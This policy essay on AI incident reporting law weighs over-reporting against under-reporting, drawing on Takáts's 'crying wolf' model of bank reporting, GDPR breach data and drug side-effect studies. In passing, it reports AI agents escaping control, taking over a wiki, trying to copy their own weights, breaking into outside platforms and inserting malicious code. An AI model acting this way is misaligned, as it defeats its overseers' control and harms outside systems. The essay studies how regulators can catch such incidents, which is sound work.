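The privilege proposed for cyberattacks best answers the objection about negligence, because it separates a company's analysis from the facts of what it did. Suppose an engineer writes after the warehouse accident that the company should have kept a human supervisor. Under the privilege, the injured worker could not obtain that sentence, but he could obtain the logs, the tests from before the accident and the required disclosure. Without the privilege, a cautious lawyer might have told the engineer not to write it, and neither the worker nor the company's other engineers would have seen it.

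But some companies already write frank reports, and victims would lose access to those reports under the privilege. A developer might also label ordinary safety work as incident response to keep it secret. The two would be hard to tell apart at an AI company that finds problems in its models every week. A law could reduce this risk by granting the privilege only once the developer files a report, and by ending it if the developer knowingly filed a false one. The developer would then have to tell the regulator about an incident before it could keep its analysis of the causes out of court.

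## Over-reporting and the risk that serious cases are missed

A reporting law can fail because officials receive too many reports or too few. If developers report every odd event to avoid a fine, a small office may never review the serious ones. US banks send the authorities millions of reports about suspicious payments a year and hear back about few of them. For now, AI regulators are more likely to receive too few reports, because few companies have to report and the legal thresholds are high. That could change quickly if legislators widen the duty to report.

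### What counts as over-reporting

*Over-reporting* means filing reports that the law does not require or that carry little information, usually to avoid the risk of a penalty. Economists who study banks call this the "crying wolf effect", which dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues describe as "excessive and useless reporting".

Some reports that the law does not require are still useful. Hennis doubted that OpenAI had to tell the European Commission about the agents that took over a dormant German wiki, but the report may still have taught officials something about how escaped agents behave. Nobody can be sure in advance whether a precautionary report will help, so a regulator that discouraged all reports that might not be required would lose some useful ones.

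Duplicate reports are a separate problem, because the law requires each of them. From January 2027, a developer whose agent escapes its control and injures someone will have to report it to four state offices, and perhaps also to the EU's AI Office and an emergency authority. Each office will then spend time on the same facts. The states' yearly summaries are anonymised, so a reader who adds up the three totals may count one incident three times.

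A company may also pad a report to hide the important fact. It could send 60 pages about a network failure and mention on page 41 that the model had tried to copy its own weights. California's statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, calls for a "short and plain statement" of the incident, so Cal OES has grounds to ask for a clearer account, but it cannot compel one.

### How a higher fine can leave officials knowing less

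US banks must file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) when they suspect money laundering. In 2024 FinCEN fined TD Bank $1.3 billion for failures that included not filing reports, but a bank faces no fine for reporting an innocent customer. Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, was one of the innocent people reported.

The economist Előd Takáts built the first formal model of this system. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, makes five main assumptions:

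- A report tells officials that the bank is suspicious but cannot convey everything the bank knows.
- The bank pays a fine only if it stayed silent about a transfer that officials later prosecute as money laundering.
- The bank can never be certain that a transfer is innocent.
- The bank has to pay for monitoring before it can spot anything suspicious.
- Nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew, so a court cannot judge whether its decision was reasonable at the time.

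Under these assumptions, the bank will report even a transfer that looks innocent if the expected fine for silence is higher than the cost of a report:

chance of laundering × chance that officials discover it × fine > cost of a report

The following figures are invented, but the results follow from Takáts's equations. Out of every 100 transfers, 10 are money laundering. The bank's monitoring judges 90% of transfers correctly, so 18 look suspicious, and nine of those are laundering. The other 82 look innocent, but one of them is laundering.

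Officials investigate harder when laundering is more likely. If a bank reports only the 18 suspicious transfers out of 100, officials uncover the truth about 80% of those and about 2% of the rest. If each report costs the bank $100, it gains by reporting innocent-looking transfers too once the fine for failing to report laundering exceeds about $420,000. It then reports all 100. Because the reports no longer help officials decide where to look, they spread their effort evenly and uncover 16% of the laundering.

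| Fine | What the bank does | Reports per 100 transfers | Share of laundering that officials uncover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | Does not monitor | 0 | 16% |
| About $67,000 to $420,000 | Reports suspicious transfers | 18 | 72% |
| More than about $420,000 | Reports everything | 100 | 16% |

The lower limit of $67,000 assumes that monitoring also costs $100 per transfer. With a smaller fine, the bank would save money by not monitoring. A very high fine leaves society worse off than no fine, because officials uncover the same 16% and the bank also pays for monitoring and 100 useless reports.

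Takáts concludes that fines for failing to report should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. Officials investigate more harmful crimes harder, so they're more likely to discover what a bank left out, and the same fine puts more pressure on the bank. If a legislature responds to a disaster by increasing both investigations and fines, regulators may therefore get less information even though they receive more reports.

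Besides lower fines, he proposes charging banks a fee for each report, because every extra report makes the others less informative. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, so that each bank would still have a reason to report less but the industry would not pay more overall. He also proposes that supervisors promise banks with a good reporting record a period free of fines.

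### The evidence from banks

The US figures up to 2004 fit the model. FinCEN's fines for missing reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered were roughly steady. FinCEN complained that banks seemed to be filing reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

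These trends don't prove that weak reports caused the fall in prosecutions. The fall began three years before FinCEN imposed its first fine of this kind, although total fines from all authorities were already rising. Prosecutors' priorities may also have changed after the September 2001 attacks. Takáts calls the evidence scattered and offers his remedies as suggestions for debate. He still makes the central claim, that more reports can mean less information, in the abstract of the 2011 published version.

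The number of reports keeps growing, and FinCEN received about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. A 2018 survey of 19 large banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, found that a median of 4% of their reports led to a follow-up enquiry from law enforcement. That figure probably understates the reports' value, because investigators can search the database years later without telling the bank, and because the banks that supplied the figures would like to file fewer reports.

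Evidence from Italian banks gives some reason to doubt that pressure to report always lowers the quality of reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used confidential data on inspections and the quality of each bank's reports to compare changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at others. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authority then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

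Unlike a fine, an inspection lets a regulator see how a bank decides which transfers to report, whereas Takáts's model assumes that nobody can check the bank's judgement afterwards. AI regulators could likewise examine how a developer classifies its incidents, as well as punishing it for missing reports.

### A small office before and after a flood

Weak reports do most harm when an office has too few staff to examine them all. Suppose an office has 1,200 hours a year for examining reports and each full examination takes 24 hours, so it can fully examine 50 reports a year. In a quiet year it receives 40 reports, including 10 about serious incidents, and it examines them all and finds all 10.

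The state then raises its fines, and developers start to report anything doubtful. The office receives 500 reports, including 15 about serious incidents. Five of these are incidents that developers would previously have kept to themselves, so the flood has brought in valuable information. But if staff choose 50 reports at random, they can expect to find only one or two of the 15:

serious cases found = serious cases reported × (examinations ÷ reports) = 15 × (50 ÷ 500) = 1.5

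The result changes if staff first sort the reports by severity. Reading each report for 12 minutes takes 100 hours in total and leaves time for 45 full examinations. If staff correctly flag 80% of the serious reports and wrongly flag 5% of the others, they will have 12 serious reports and 24 others to examine. They have time for all 36, so they find 12 serious cases, two more than in the quiet year.

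| Situation | Reports | Serious cases among them | Full examinations possible | Serious cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet year | 40 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Flood, no sorting | 500 | 15 | 50 | 1.5 |
| Flood, poor sorting | 500 | 15 | 45 | About 3 |
| Flood, good sorting | 500 | 15 | 45 | 12 |

The row for poor sorting assumes that staff pick out only half of the serious reports, along with 20% of the others. They would then have about 105 reports to examine but time for only 45. The benefit of sorting therefore depends on whether staff can recognise a serious AI incident from a short description.

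### How an AI office could sort its reports

In a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks "for years to come", along with which companies the law should cover and how detailed their safety frameworks should be. One member of the writing group has since joined Cal OES, which will have to make that first choice. Other contributors have moved to Anthropic and OpenAI.

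An office has to start sorting reports while it still receives few of them, because the number may rise sharply before officials can design a sorting system. An office that has classified its first 20 incidents by hand will also have examples for training new staff.

The reporting form could make sorting much easier. Besides the few details that the states already require, an official deciding what to read first needs to know:

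- whether the danger is continuing
- whether anyone has been hurt
- whether the model reached systems outside the developer's control
- whether the model concealed what it was doing

Asking developers for facts on the reporting form would be more reliable than asking them to rate the incident's severity, because a low rating would attract less attention. Officials could put any report of a continuing danger at the top of the list and call the developer the same day.

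Sorting reports by sender would be riskier. The state offices do not have to review reports from the public, so an overloaded office might leave them until last. Most would probably be about minor faults in chatbots. But a report from a customer, or from a company that an agent has broken into, may be the only sign that a developer has stayed silent. An official should at least check whether a public report matches an incident a developer has already reported.

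The office also needs to check the reports it has set aside. In the example with good sorting, staff have time for nine more examinations, which they could use on a random sample of the remaining 464 reports. Three of those 464 are serious, so the chance of finding at least one is only about 6%. The office would learn very little from a single year's sample about how many serious cases its sorting misses, and would have to combine several years' samples or examine a larger one.

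### Data breaches in the UK and drug side effects

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, required organisations to report most breaches of personal data within 72 hours. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office said in its review *GDPR: One Year On* (2019) that it received about 14,000 reports from 25 May 2018 to 1 May 2019, up from about 3,300 in the year from April 2017, when most organisations had no duty to report.

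The office closed more than 12,000 of the new cases within the year. Only about 17.5% required the organisation to take action, and fewer than 0.5% led to an improvement plan or a fine. The deputy commissioner, James Dipple-Johnstone, said in September 2018 that some organisations were over-reporting because they wanted to manage their risk or thought they had to report everything. About 500 people a week were calling the office's breach line, and roughly a third of them decided after talking to staff that they did not need to file a report.

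A fourfold increase in reports does not by itself show over-reporting, because a new duty is supposed to produce more reports. A report that requires no action may describe a real breach that the organisation has already dealt with. But the telephone line shows how an office can prevent some unnecessary reports at little cost. AI offices could offer the same service much more easily, since they will deal with a few companies instead of hundreds of thousands.

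Medicine has the opposite problem. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of side effects reported with the number researchers found or estimated by other means. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. For half of the studies, the figure was between 82% and 98%. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

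Doctors usually gain little from reporting suspected drug reactions and often cannot tell whether a drug caused the symptom. An AI developer has a legal duty to report and much better records, so the 94% figure is not a fair estimate for AI. The review still shows that even serious cases can go unreported.

A system can suffer from over-reporting and under-reporting at the same time. The US Food and Drug Administration receives about two million reports of side effects a year, mostly through drug companies, even though doctors leave many reactions unreported. Officials overwhelmed by reports therefore cannot assume that the serious cases are among them.

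### Which error is likelier for AI

Neither Cal OES nor the AI Office had published a count of incident reports by early December 2026. The yearly summaries due from Cal OES starting in 2027 will count only the reports it receives, so they will not show how many incidents should have been reported.

Takáts's inequality helps predict whether developers will report an incident when they are unsure the law requires it. Suppose a large developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the law covers an incident and a 20% chance that officials would find out about it. Even at California's maximum of $1 million, the expected fine for staying silent is only $10,000, which may be less than the cost of legal advice for preparing a report. The EU's maximum for a company with €20 billion in turnover is €600 million, which makes the expected fine €6 million, so the EU is more likely to receive precautionary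 reports.

The rest of the model fits AI less well. A bank makes millions of decisions a year about transfers, and investigators rarely have time to discuss a single decision with the bank. Officials who handle AI incident reports can phone the developer and ask what a short report means. The developer's logs can also show later what it knew, unless it has deleted them.

The incidents that have come to light in 2026 suggest under-reporting, or at least that nobody had to report many of them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) says that after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that they had "not previously discovered or disclosed". *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models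 escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. GovAI also cites an attempt by agents to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

Some of these incidents fell below the legal thresholds, so a developer that didn't report them may have obeyed the law. Others went unreported because the developer didn't notice them. Higher fines would do little about either group. Changing the thresholds would make the first group reportable, and better monitoring would help developers notice more of the second.

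A missed report is worse than an unnecessary one because it could leave a dangerous agent running, while an unnecessary report wastes some hours of staff time. As long as an office can read everything it receives, it should prefer getting a few weak reports to missing a serious one.

A wider duty to report could soon bring in more reports than an office can read. In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended expanding incident reporting, and others have proposed adding near misses. OpenAI told California's investigators about 80 cases in which it had lost control of its models. If six developers each reported that many in a year, an office would receive 480 reports, almost as many as in the example above.

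Automated monitoring could produce far more reports. When Anthropic searched for break-ins, it flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review and found four break-ins. Raw alerts like these would be useless to a state office, so any wider reporting duty should require a person, or at least a second review, to confirm that an event happened.

Extending the duty beyond frontier developers would increase the number of reports even more. Matias and Zhang argue that smaller models and widely available agents also need independent incident reporting. They cite University of Toronto research showing that models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. By early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. If even 1% of 200,000 tools each led to one report a year, an office would receive 2,000 reports annually. The danger they describe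 is real, but an office would need automatic sorting and many more staff to handle that many.

### Remedies that would not silence useful reports

Clear thresholds remove much of the doubt that leads companies to over-report. Banks, for example, must report any cash transaction above $10,000. Criminals evade this rule by splitting larger sums into smaller deposits, so banks must also report "suspicious" activity. According to Takáts, the authorities deliberately leave that word vague so that neither criminals nor banks can rely on a simple rule.

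AI regulators have less reason to be vague about what must be reported, because a developer cannot usually divide a model's escape or a theft of weights into smaller events to avoid reporting it. But a list of reportable events can cover only the dangers its drafters foresaw, so a voluntary channel for other events would still be useful.

A short first notice, followed by a fuller report, also lets the office sort notices quickly and ask for details only where it needs them. Developers should be able to withdraw a notice if their investigation shows the event was not reportable. The office should keep a record of withdrawn notices, because a company that withdraws all its notices might be using the procedure to avoid scrutiny.

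One report shared among authorities would reduce duplication. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record. The White House's task force, under Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, is designing a reporting process that could provide a single report if California and New York accepted that process in place of their own.

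Until then, the three states could agree on a common form and give each incident a reference number, so that they don't count it more than once in their summaries. The EU could use the same number even if it required more facts. Sharing reports more widely increases the risk of a leak, because each office that holds the details of an unrepaired weakness is another target for hackers. The common record could therefore contain the basic facts, with the most sensitive details available only to officials who need them.

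A shared report would not stop several authorities from punishing the same mistake. Takáts describes how the criminal prosecution of AmSouth Bank in Mississippi alarmed other banks, which felt that too many organisations could penalise them. The US Department of Justice then centralised decisions on such prosecutions. State attorneys general could similarly agree that one of them would take the lead when a developer fails to report an AI incident, which would reduce the pressure on developers to report every incident to every authority.

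Developers would also have less reason to send doubtful reports if they could not be fined for honestly judging that an incident fell below the reporting threshold. To prevent abuse, the law could require the developer to record, before the deadline, what it knew and why it decided not to report, so that an official could later check whether the decision was reasonable. The protection should not cover a developer that did not check its logs or left out facts that favoured reporting.

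This rule would suit AI better than Takáts's fee for each report. A fee would discourage useful reports as well as weak ones, and AI offices have seen no sign yet of the excess reporting that would justify it. New York charges large developers a share of running costs, but that share does not depend on how many reports they file, so it gives them no reason to withhold reports.

All of these measures need people who can recognise a serious incident. California has recently enacted two laws that could help the state find outside experts, according to the Governor of California. One creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and the other sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. These experts could help Cal OES sort reports when many arrive at once, provided they do not also work for the developers whose incidents they are sorting.
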